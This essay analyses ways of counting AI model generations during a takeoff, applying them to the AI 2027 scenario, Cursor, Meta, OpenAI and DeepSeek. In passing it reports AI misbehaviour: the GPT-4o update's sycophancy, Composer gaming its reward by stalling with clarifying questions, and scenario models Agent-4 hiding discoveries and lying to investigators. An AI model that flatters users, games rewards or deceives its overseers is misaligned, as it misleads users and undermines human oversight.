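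In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 30% chance that by 2027 AI would build its own successor with no human involvement, and roughly a 60% chance that this would happen by the end of 2028. His milestone depends on how a model is made as well as on how capable its makers are. If a company had an AI that could build its successor alone but kept people involved for safety reasons, the milestone would not be met.

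### A count that progress can't change

With a list of four tiers, going from the superhuman coder to superintelligence takes three new generations, whether that happens in ten months or fifty years. Under the effective-compute rule, by contrast, a larger total improvement always means more generations.

A forecaster can add a generation by inserting a tier. Suppose a new tier sits halfway between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, with two years of human-only work on each side. The multiplier there would be about 11, and the 4.8-month interval would split into intervals of 3.3 and 1.5 months. The number of generations would rise from three to four, giving readers one more handover to check, but the AI and the date of superintelligence would stay the same.

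No new generation begins after the last tier arrives, even though the multiplier in AI 2027 keeps rising to a million by 2035, 500 times its value at superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that such large multipliers partly describe discoveries that humans would never have made on their own. For those discoveries, the human-only time and the multiplier are both infinite, so dividing one by the other no longer gives an interval.

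The count is also a poor measure of how many models a company trains, because one model can pass two tiers and several models can fall within one. If a company trains three models from random weights and none reaches the next tier, there are three new generations under the pretraining rule and none under this one.

### Bottlenecks inside a tier

Some critics argue that the multipliers are impossible because of Amdahl's law, which says that if a share $w$ of the work doesn't speed up at all, the whole process can't run more than $1/w$ times faster. For example, if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, the multiplier can't exceed 10. For a multiplier of 25, the work that AI can't speed up has to be less than 4% of the total. For 250 it has to be less than 0.4%, and for 2,000 less than 0.05%.

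Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law limits how fast a company can carry out a given list of steps, but a better researcher would choose different steps. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed them up. If AI picks experiments that are each three times as useful, the company can still progress more than twice as fast. They add that AI-generated data could ease another bottleneck critics mention, the need to gather data from people.

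This answers the arithmetic well, but it makes the argument depend on research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe the best possible taste is at least a thousand times better than top humans' taste. Their evidence is that the best researchers seem far ahead of the median, with no sign of levelling off at the top. They call the extrapolation beyond human ability highly speculative. If taste levels off soon after the human range, the work that AI can't speed up limits the multiplier again.

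Lifland's newer model treats the bottleneck more explicitly. In the AXRP interview, he says that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times faster, because the company would still have the same chips for experiments and the same judgement about which ones to run. He expects most of a very fast takeoff to come from better judgement, which gets more out of each experiment.

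The definitions also mean that a system that is poor at some essential part of the job isn't yet a superhuman AI researcher, however good it is at the rest. A stubborn bottleneck would therefore delay the tier's arrival instead of lowering the multiplier that comes with it. Part of the objection then applies to the estimate of four years of human-only work. If the last missing skill took people 12 years to develop, the interval would be 14 months instead of 4.8, with the same multipliers. AI research involves maintaining huge training systems, gathering data and testing models as well as designing algorithms, so such a skill could be overlooked in many areas.

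A system in that position could be far better than any human at coding and most parts of research while still counting as the previous generation. People who waited for the next tier before testing it again would miss most of those gains.

Some of the delay may come from work that has to happen in sequence. For the August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project adjusted the model's output for steps it might leave out. In a quarter of the simulations, he set a minimum of six months from Automated Coder to TED-AI. The updated model already simulates training runs, but the AI 2027 supplement doesn't. The supplement's last interval is 1.9 months, much shorter than a 100-day pretraining run. An interval that short is possible because Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the company generally stops retraining from scratch once it has a superhuman coder.

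## A generation as any update to the weights

A company that stops retraining its model from scratch can still change the model's weights every day. The weight-update rule counts each change as a new generation, however small it is. Applying the rule takes no measurement of capability or compute, but a reader has to decide which changes count. There are three readings:

- Every training step counts. Training processes data in batches and adjusts the weights after each one.
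- Every checkpoint that replaces the working model counts. The working model is the copy that does the company's own work, such as generating training data or running experiments.
- Every version that the developer puts into use counts. This means a checkpoint that the developer has approved for the people who rely on the model, whether customers or staff.

Suppose a company trains one model for 100 days with reinforcement learning. Each step takes ten minutes, the newest checkpoint replaces the working model once a day, and customers get a new version every 25 days. Those 100 days contain 14,400 generations if every step counts as one, 100 if every working checkpoint does, four if every customer version does, and none under the pretraining rule.

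Steps are a poor unit because their number depends on the batch size, the amount of data processed in each step. If the company doubles it, the same data takes half as many steps and produces much the same model. Checkpoints and versions suit a takeoff forecast better, because a system can only help to make its successor once somebody uses it.

### Training methods that keep replacing the model

In reinforcement learning, each update shifts the weights towards actions that earned a high reward. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, uses a standard formula to explain why the newest copy should take over quickly:

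$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a\mid s,\theta)\,R(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $J$ is the average reward, and $\pi(a\mid s,\theta)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, for which it gets reward $R$. The left side is the direction to move the weights. The right side is an average over actions that the current model takes. After an update, the developer only has actions from the previous model, so it needs to run the new checkpoint to collect new ones.

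Iterated distillation and amplification gives a more distinct sequence of models. As AI 2027 describes it, the company starts with a model, $M_0$, and uses far more compute than usual on each answer. It lets the model think for longer, runs many copies in parallel and keeps only the best results. This slow, expensive system is $\mathrm{Amp}(M_0)$. The company then trains a model, $M_1$, to get the same results quickly and cheaply. $M_1$ takes over, and the company amplifies it in turn:

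$$M_0 \to \mathrm{Amp}(M_0) \to M_1 \to \mathrm{Amp}(M_1) \to M_2 \to \dots$$

The Go program AlphaGo became superhuman in this way, with a search through possible moves as part of the amplification.

Each $M_n$ is a natural generation if the company finishes one round before starting the next. In the scenario, OpenBrain instead uses reinforcement learning to keep training the same weights on the results of Agent-3's long reasoning, so there are no clear boundaries between rounds. The method needs a reliable way to grade answers. Early versions worked on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and the scenario assumes that by 2027 models can also judge vaguer things, such as the quality of finished work. If they can't, later training would include mistakes that the grader missed.

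Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* defines continual learning as updating a model's weights from deployment. Most chatbots don't do this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a model during a chat has no effect on its weights, because developers adjust them in big chunks before release. One obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the weights stored before.

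*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes alternating two phases to avoid this. In the wake phase, new information goes into the parts of the network that change fastest. In the sleep phase, the system takes in little or no new data. It activates unused weights, trains them to reproduce what the fast parts have learned, and then trains on examples it generates itself. The updated model takes over when the next wake phase begins, so one sleep would be one generation. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, which covers Google's October 2026 post about the method, the model learned a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused it to forget them.

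Predictions differ on how soon continual learning will work well. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that it would take more than a few years. Continual learning may also prove unnecessary. Some optimists expect models to take in so much text at once that six months of experience on a job would fit in their context window. Such a model could learn for six months without counting as a new generation under this rule.

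### Agent-2's daily updates

Agent-2 in AI 2027 is the clearest use of the weight-update rule in a takeoff scenario. OpenBrain trains it almost continuously with reinforcement learning on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Every day the company replaces the weights with a version trained on data from the previous day's version. By March 2027, three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies generate the data, and another two update the weights.

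Each daily update completes a loop in which one model helps make the next, but the improvement per loop is small. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows about 0.6% on an average day, and one 10x generation takes a year of daily generations. At five times that pace, it grows about 3% a day, and one 10x generation takes about ten weeks.

### Deployed models that change every few hours

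Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, already updates some of its models more often than OpenBrain does. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor records which suggestions programmers accept and uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when to make one. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

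$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%.

In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step, which allows 12 to 16 cycles a day. Jain contrasts this with most other providers, which give users a new model only every few months, in a named release. The three readings of the rule nearly coincide at Cursor because customers use the checkpoint that generates the data for the next step.

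Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from conversations with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint for regressions and deploys it if the results are good.

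Meta makes larger updates at longer intervals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 "generations" of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. All started from Meta's Llama 3.1, so none is a new generation under the pretraining rule. In each cycle, Meta collected data from the current version, trained reward models on it, and used them to retrain the chat model. It tested seven versions internally before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight afterwards.

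| System | Time between updates | Published gain from all the updates together |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | 28% higher acceptance rate, with 21% fewer suggestions |
| Composer 1.5 | 5 hours at the fastest | 2.28% rise in edits that stay in the code, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages |
| Meta's AI characters | about 5 to 8 weeks after launch | Instruction following up from 59.2% to 84.8% |

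The interval for Meta is uncertain because deployments ended in April 2025 according to the paper's abstract, but the work continued until September according to its introduction.

None of the three reports gives an average gain per update. Meta's 25.6-point rise over 15 versions works out to an average of 1.7 points each. Cursor doesn't disclose how many updates produced its totals, so the same calculation isn't possible. If Composer's 2.28% came from 30 updates, the average gain would be about 0.08%. Measuring a gain 30 times smaller with the same relative precision takes about 900 times as much data. Meta's tests would also be too slow, since they compared each deployed version with a baseline for seven days, and Composer could go through 33 updates in that time. One of the eight versions in Meta's tests didn't beat its baseline, and a developer that updates every few hours probably couldn't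 tell which of its updates had failed in the same way.

Frequent updating also happens in research. For *Interactive Training* (2025), researchers spent two months training a model that simulates a computer's operating system by predicting the next screen. They put the model online, collected 14 days of data from real users, and fed the data into a training run that never stopped. New checkpoints continuously replaced the live model. The researchers report significant improvement but illustrate it with examples instead of a score.

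*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) shows in a controlled experiment that a second round of updates can add to the gains from the first. The researchers trained a small language model on existing feedback, deployed it on new tasks with simulated users, and trained it again on the resulting feedback. The model improved after each round with every method they compared. The experiment covered only two rounds with simulated users, so it gives little evidence about the effect of a hundredth round with real users.

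Product names don't reliably show whether a model was newly pretrained. Cursor gave Composer 2.5 a new version number, but built both it and Composer 2 on the same pretrained checkpoint, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't proactively announce it. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

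The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update.

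OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, all under the same name. One of its conclusions was that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch." The episode is good evidence that an update can matter much more than its developer expects, but weaker evidence about the size of the update, because OpenAI didn't publish how much the weights had changed.

### What the count leaves out

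Under this definition, the sycophantic update and a routine Composer checkpoint each count as one generation. A developer could also double the count by splitting every update in two, without building a better model.

Read literally, this definition also counts reversals as generations. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o and its return to the old version each changed the weights in use, so they would count as two new generations in under a week, even though the second restored the earlier model. Composer checkpoints that fail their tests never reach users, so they count as training steps but not as versions.

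Some updates don't build on each other. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a paper in which researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains don't add up, whereas a takeoff forecast needs each generation to build on the previous one.

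Copies of the same model can also end up with different weights. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that periodically turns its recent context into lasting changes in part of its weights, then clears its short-term memory. If a company ran 1,000 such copies on separate tasks and each did this ten times a day, there would be 10,000 weight updates a day, and probably no two copies would match. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would also create parallel lines of updates. In AI 2027, China steals one day's weights of Agent-2 while OpenBrain keeps updating its own, so the two hold different versions.

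Even within a single copy, one update may change only part of the network. Behrouz and colleagues build on a design in which some blocks change more often than others. If three blocks change after every 1, 16 and 256 inputs respectively, 256 inputs produce 273 updates, and only one of them changes the slowest block, which holds the most durable knowledge.

The rule also misses changes outside the weights, such as OpenAI's Sunday fix to the system prompt, which changed how ChatGPT behaved for many users.

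### Counting accumulated change

A natural repair is to start a new generation only when the changes since the last one add up to enough. Let $\theta_g$ be the weights at the start of the current generation, $\theta_t$ the weights now, and $D$ some measure of the difference between the two models. A new generation begins when

$$D(\theta_t, \theta_g) \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the threshold, and $\theta_t$ then becomes the new reference point. After a full rollback, $D$ returns to its earlier value, so the reversal doesn't add to the count.

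Each checkpoint has to be compared with the start of the generation, not with the previous update, because many small changes can add up. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, but it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so at one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. They report that the rate of editing would otherwise have fallen precipitously. Comparing each checkpoint with the one from five hours earlier might have shown almost no change.

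Under this repaired rule, the time between generations depends on whether successive updates push the weights in the same direction. If every update moves them a distance $d$ in the same direction, they reach the threshold $\delta$ after $\delta/d$ updates. If the directions are random, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so reaching the threshold takes about $(\delta/d)^2$ updates. With a threshold 20 times the size of one update, the next generation begins after 20 updates in the first case and about 400 in the second. At one update every five hours, that is about four days and 83 days, respectively.

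The share of weights changed is easy to calculate but a poor choice for $D$. In an earlier experiment that The Rio Times also mentions, GPT-6 Astra edited just 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Each Composer cycle adjusts all the weights, but many cycles together changed its published measures of user behaviour by only a few per cent. Under a threshold based on the share of weights changed, every Composer update would count as a new generation and the maths edit would not.

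Training compute is another possible measure, and some legal thresholds for modified models use it. Developers can record it, and a continuously retrained system such as the one in Davidson's toy model would begin a new generation whenever its training compute had grown by the chosen factor. This rule is close to the effective-compute rule. It would also miss the maths edit if the edit used little or no training compute, and it might miss the GPT-4o update.

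Behaviour is closest to what people examining a model care about, so the developer could give both versions the same tests and count a new generation when the scores differ by more than noise would explain. On a test of 500 questions where both versions score about 50%, chance produces a gap of more than six points about 5% of the time, if their answers are independent. With a six-point threshold, a developer that tested every five-hourly update would count a false new generation about every four days. A larger test allows a lower threshold, but only for the behaviours it covers. GPT-4o's update passed OpenAI's behavioural tests because none of them measured sycophancy, so no threshold on those scores would have caught the sycophancy.

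## One scenario counted four ways: AI 2027

AI 2027 (Kokotajlo et al.) gives each fictional model an arrival month, describes how OpenBrain trains it, and estimates how much it speeds up research. That is enough detail to apply all four counting rules to the same events. The window is 245 days long, from 1 March 2027, when OpenBrain has just built Agent-3, to 1 November, when Agent-5 arrives.

AI 2027 dates events only by month, so this count assumes that each happens on the first of its month. It also assumes that the window includes its last day but not its first. Agent-3 is therefore the starting point, and Agent-5 falls just inside the window. In a November 2025 note, the co-authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later.

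### The named systems

| System | First appears | How OpenBrain trains it | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Late 2025, already public | $10^{27}$ FLOP | not given |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, with frequent updates afterwards | 1.5 in early 2026, 2 by January 2027 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost continuous reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | New methods of reasoning and of learning from its own long efforts | 4 in March, 10 in June |
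| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Further training of a copy of Agent-3 | 50 in September, 70 in October |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Agent-4 rewrites much of its own weights | not given |

The jumps in compute between named models are uneven even before the window opens. Agent-0 uses 50 times as much compute as GPT-4, but Agent-1 uses only four times as much as Agent-0. The jump to Agent-1 is one generation if a generation means 4x compute, and 0.3 of one if it means 100x. OpenBrain's new data centres could train a model with $10^{28}$ FLOP in 150 days, 2.5 times Agent-1's compute. (This is given as a thousand times GPT-4's compute, but the figures work out to 500.) *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) bases the story's training runs on estimates of how many AI chips exist and who owns them, counted in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

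Much of the improvement happens without a change of model name. Agent-3 starts with a multiplier of 4, only a third higher than Agent-2's, and reaches 10 by June. The company's multiplier is 25 in August, before Agent-4 appears, and Agent-4's own multiplier rises from 50 to 70 in about a month. AI 2027 says in a footnote that OpenBrain would probably release models more often than every eight months, but that the scenario omits the incremental ones for brevity. The number of named models therefore partly reflects a choice to keep the story short.

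### Looking for a fresh pretraining run

OpenBrain is already post-training Agent-2 in January 2027, so that model's pretraining run began well before the window. It is unclear whether Agent-3 had its own pretraining run. Its file is about 10 terabytes at full precision, compared with about three for the stolen checkpoint of Agent-2, which suggests that Agent-3 is a larger network, but the two files may store their weights at different precision. Even if Agent-3 had its own run, that run would have started before 1 March, so it would fall outside the window under the pretraining rule, which counts runs by their starting dates.

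In June, the company chooses near-continuous reinforcement learning over new giant training runs. With software improving ten times as fast as usual, chips now limit its progress. The choice makes sense because, at that speed, a 100-day run would finish with algorithms that are almost three years of ordinary progress out of date.

AI 2027 gives conflicting evidence on whether Agent-4 comes from a fresh training run. In a box on how the models' goals change, Agent-4 "begins life as a copy of Agent-3" and then goes through a much larger and more data-efficient course of training, so it isn't a fresh run. But a footnote to the September chapter describes an architecture that did well at small scale, which OpenBrain then scaled up and can now train in about three weeks on much of its cluster. Developers usually train a new architecture from random weights. The footnote also puts the compute for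 such a system at $4 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, ten times Agent-1's, which would be a giant run only about two months after OpenBrain decided against giant runs.

If the footnote describes a fresh run that finished by 1 September, the run began around 11 August and the count is one. More likely, it describes further training of Agent-3, because in the box AI 2027 explains Agent-4's goals as a gradual distortion of Agent-3's, which requires the same weights. In that case, the three weeks could be post-training.

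Agent-3-mini, which OpenBrain releases in July, might also count as a new generation. It is a smaller, distilled version of Agent-3 that costs a tenth as much to run. Under the rule, it counts if its training started from random weights, even though it is less capable than Agent-3. The count is therefore at most two, and most likely zero.

### Agent-5

Agent-5 is harder to classify. In September, OpenBrain expects it to have a significantly different architecture, arguably a completely new paradigm, which suggests a fresh training run. But in the race ending, in which OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, Agent-5 comes from Agent-4's weights, according to a footnote. Agent-4 experiments on tiny neural networks until it can explain how they work, turns what it learns into more efficient algorithms, and scales these techniques up until it can identify the important circuits in its own network. It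 then untangles those circuits and rewrites much of its weights as code.

This process doesn't start from random weights, so Agent-5 isn't a new generation under the pretraining rule. But the process doesn't resemble post-training either. Ordinary training makes small changes that each improve performance a little, so it can get stuck where no small change helps. Agent-4 understands what its circuits do and can replace a clumsy one, for example by building in a calculator. If the likelier account of Agent-4 is right, Agent-3 and Agent-5 belong to the same generation under the pretraining rule, although Agent-5 is partly a conventional computer program.

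The weight-update rule counts the whole redesign as one update, or as many updates if Agent-4 makes the changes in stages. It cannot count changes that turn weights into code, because training no longer adjusts that code. Counting Agent-5 as a new generation would require looking at its abilities or design.

### Tiers and names

Two tiers arrive in the window, the superhuman AI researcher in August and the superintelligent AI researcher in November. Artificial superintelligence follows in December, a month too late to count. These three tiers arrive five months, three months and one month, respectively, after the tier before them. Compared with the medians Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated, the first arrives a month late, the second on time and superintelligence four months early.

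The scenario also introduces two new names, Agent-4 in September and Agent-5 in November, but the names only partly match the tiers. The chapter that introduces Agent-4 is titled "Agent-4, the Superhuman AI Researcher", yet the scenario's list of milestones dates that tier to August, when Agent-4 is still "upcoming". Either a late version of Agent-3 reached the tier, or an unfinished Agent-4 did. Agent-5 does fit its tier, the superintelligent AI researcher. It is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above a typical OpenBrain scientist, which is the gap that defines the tier.

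Agent-5 reaches superintelligence in December and keeps its name until 2029, even though its copies think so fast that the first half of 2028 is about a century of subjective time for them. Someone who counted only names would see no progress after November 2027.

The counts for tiers and names also depend on the exact dates. If Agent-5 and the November tier arrived mid-month, each count would fall from two to one. AI 2027 estimates that progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in its story. At a fifth of the speed, the first tier after the superhuman coder would take 25 months, so no tier would begin within the window, but OpenBrain could still update the weights 245 times.

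### Thirteen years of software progress

The progress multiplier can also show how much software progress the window contains. Multiplying the length of each period by its multiplier gives the number of months people would need to make the same progress without AI.

| Period in 2027 | Multiplier | Calendar months | Months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to May | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| June and July | 10 | 2 | 20 |
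| August | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| September and October | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | | 8 | 157 |

The total is about 13 years, and almost two-thirds of it comes from the last two months. Using Agent-4's multiplier of 70 for October raises it to 177 months, or just under 15 years. (Agent-4's copies also think about 50 times as fast as people, but that is a different measure from the 50 in the table.)

Converting years into generations requires a rate. If ordinary software progress raises effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, the figure in *Situational Awareness*, the window contains 6.5 orders of magnitude. By the step formula, that is 3.3 steps of 100x, 6.5 of 10x, 10.9 of 4x or 21.7 of 2x. Training compute growing at the same rate would add only about 0.3 orders of magnitude over eight months, which barely changes the counts.

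At that rate, a 10x step takes two years of ordinary progress, so six generations fit in the window, finishing on about 7 July, 20 August, 9 September, 24 September, 9 October and 23 October. The first takes more than four months, and the last three take about two weeks each. The story's multiplier jumps from one month to the next, so a smoother rise would move these dates.

The number of generations depends heavily on the assumed rate. In the co-authors' illustration, the cost of a GPT-4-class model halves every year, a change of only 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the window contains 3.9 orders of magnitude, or 13 generations of 2x each. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly rate, the same window contains 13 orders of magnitude, or more than 43 such generations.

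### Diminishing returns

All three calculations assume that the thirteenth year of research yields as much as the first. AI 2027 warns against this assumption. In its GPT-4 illustration, progress levels off after five to ten halvings, or 1.5 to 3 orders of magnitude. Its September chapter also predicts that OpenBrain, making a year of progress every week, will soon reach the limits of "the Agent-4 paradigm".

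If the first 10x gain takes two ordinary years and each later one takes 50% longer than the one before, thirteen years produce about 3.6 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5. That is three complete 10x generations instead of six, and one complete 100x generation instead of three. There would also be only one 100x generation if total gains stopped at three orders of magnitude.

Forethought's range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude for gains on the same chips starts from full automation of AI research, which OpenBrain reaches around August. Without diminishing returns, the next three months use up 5.2 of those orders of magnitude. By this rough check, the 6.5 total is possible, but if the low end of the range is right, little remains to be gained when Agent-5 arrives.

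Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the first gap between these tiers would take 4 years of human-only work and the second 19. The story's multipliers provide 2.7 and 10.4 years of that work. To finish in the time the story allows, OpenBrain would need average multipliers of 9.6 and 76, compared with 6.4 and 42 in the table.

The dates are still possible, since both of the story's figures are within the supplement's 80% ranges. Rounding to whole months could also explain most of the discrepancy. If the last tier arrives at the end of November and the multiplier is 70 in October and November, the total is 20.6 years.

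The 23 years don't convert to 11.5 orders of magnitude at the same constant rate, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. The later years therefore contain less progress than the earlier ones.

### Daily updates and the full count

The 245 weight updates assume that OpenBrain keeps up Agent-2's daily schedule throughout the window. The near-continuous reinforcement learning in June makes that plausible, but the story doesn't give a schedule for Agent-3 or Agent-4. OpenBrain may also run more than one series of updates. If it trains a copy of Agent-3 to become Agent-4 while still improving Agent-3, each series adds one generation a day.

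With a multiplier of 4, a daily update contains four days of ordinary progress, or about 1.3% more effective compute at the assumed rate. With a multiplier of 50, it contains 50 days of progress, or about 17% more. An update in September is therefore a much bigger change than one in March, though each counts as one generation.

| Counting rule | New generations, 1 March to 1 November 2027 | Mean interval |
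|---|---|---|
| Fresh pretraining run | 0, or 1 if Agent-4 had its own run | More than 8 months, or 8 |
| Effective compute, 100x step | 3 | 2.4 months |
| Effective compute, 10x step | 6 | 1.2 months |
| Effective compute, 4x step | About 11 | 3 weeks |
| Effective compute, 2x step | About 22 | 11 days |
| Capability tier | 2 | 4 months |
| Weight update, one a day | 245 | 1 day |
| New name (not one of the four rules) | 2 | 4 months |

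The mean intervals for effective compute are the length of the window divided by the unrounded number of steps. They are poor guides to any particular month because effective compute takes more than four months to grow 10x at the start of the window and two weeks at the end. The public would see only one new OpenBrain model, Agent-3-mini, because the company keeps the full versions of Agent-3 and Agent-4 to itself.

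### The slowdown ending

The story splits in October, when a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside researchers help investigate Agent-4, and OpenBrain shuts it down after they find that it has been hiding its discoveries. The company then trains Safer-1, which reasons in English so that people can follow its thinking.

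Safer-1 uses Agent-2's pretraining, without the vector-based reasoning and memory that OpenBrain added later. It speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The window still contains two new names, Agent-4 and Safer-1, but the second is now less capable than the first. The pretraining count doesn't change, because Safer-1 has no new pretraining run. The number of tiers falls to one, because the superintelligent AI researcher doesn't arrive by November.

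The answer is less clear under the effective-compute rule. OpenBrain still knows the methods that made Agent-4 powerful but chooses not to use some of them. If effective compute measures the best methods the company knows, Safer-1 doesn't reduce it. If it measures the model in use, OpenBrain has to regain the lost capability before another generation can begin. That takes until about January 2028, when Safer-2 roughly matches Agent-4 as it was in October.

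The later names in this ending mostly follow what people know about a model's safety.

- Safer-1 is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't have the goals its developers intended, but its reasoning is readable.
- Safer-2 is both readable and aligned, thanks to a new training method.
- Safer-3 arrives in February 2028. It is harder to read, but researchers accept the argument for its safety and let it design its successor.
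- Safer-4, the successor, is superintelligent and arrives in April.

OpenBrain trains many other misaligned models between Safer-1 and Safer-2 but names none of them. Each would count as at least one generation under the weight-update rule. The named models are roughly those that people accepted as a basis for the next one, and they appear at intervals of three months, one month and two months.

During the investigation, the researchers also treat versions of Agent-4 as separate systems. They isolate frozen copies from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its research. Because the copies can't agree on a story, they tell contradictory lies. With a multiplier of 50, neighbouring copies are about a year of ordinary progress apart, so the researchers are comparing very different systems with the same name.

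### DeepCent and AI 2040

DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company, seems to follow a different naming rule. It steals Agent-2 in February 2027 and by August has tested, deployed and post-trained it, but AI 2027 still calls the model Agent-2. DeepCent then has to train its own models, and the next named model is DeepCent-1. This looks like the pretraining rule, though AI 2027 doesn't describe DeepCent-1's training. If DeepCent also updates the stolen weights every day, those updates form a separate series of generations under the weight-update rule.

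Consensus-1 is named for its political origin. In both endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs design it together to replace themselves under a treaty. It would have the same name whether it started from random weights or from either side's weights.

In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo describes the AI Futures Project's later scenario, AI 2040, as a proposal and not a prediction, and discusses how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development. The number of generations in a plan like this reflects how fast its writers think AI should develop, so it isn't evidence of how fast takeoff would be.

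The counting rule would matter even more in a treaty, such as one that allowed each company one new generation a year. If the treaty counted fresh pretraining runs and exempted distilled models, OpenBrain could do everything it does between March and November 2027, but if it counted weight updates, the company would use up its allowance in a day.

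## Released models from GPT-4 to GPT-6 counted four ways

AI 2027 describes how OpenBrain trains each of its models. Real developers publish release dates but often don't disclose how they trained a model, so applying the four rules to released models takes more inference. This section covers the 1,269 days (just under 42 months) from 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to 3 September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

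### What version numbers track

OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025, and 13 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It released six numbered versions between GPT-5 and Astra, GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.6, but only two between GPT-4 and GPT-5, first GPT-4.5 and then GPT-4.1. Most of its other updates between GPT-4 and GPT-5 kept an old number, as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did. Its strongest models in the year before GPT-5 belonged to a separate series that included o1 and o3.

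Version numbers partly reflect marketing decisions. Before Astra's release, OpenAI hadn't decided whether to call it GPT-6 or another GPT-5 model such as GPT-5.7, according to a news report excerpted in *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about the model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. If OpenAI had released it under that name, GPT-5 would have arrived in February 2025 and been a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than the GPT-5 it actually released.

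One number can also cover very different models. In the September 2026 edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6, a gap of about what the best models gain in a year. Anthropic used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for one model in June 2024 and for a better one in October, which many users call Claude 3.6 Sonnet. It has also given one model two names. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

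### DeepSeek's fresh runs

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and describes how it trained them, which makes the pretraining rule easier to apply. It released V3 in December 2024 and trained each of the later models described here from existing weights, not random ones. R1, released 25 days after V3, is V3's pretrained network after a large amount of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May without pretraining a new network for either. For V3.1, it continued pretraining from the original V3 checkpoint, mainly so that the model could handle longer texts. For V3.2, it trained V3.1's weights further with an attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each piece of text to earlier ones) that needs less computation.

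| Release | Date | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Fresh pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | not given | 133.1 | Yes |
| R1 | January 2025 | not given | 139.7 | No |
| V3, updated | March 2025 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 137.1 | No |
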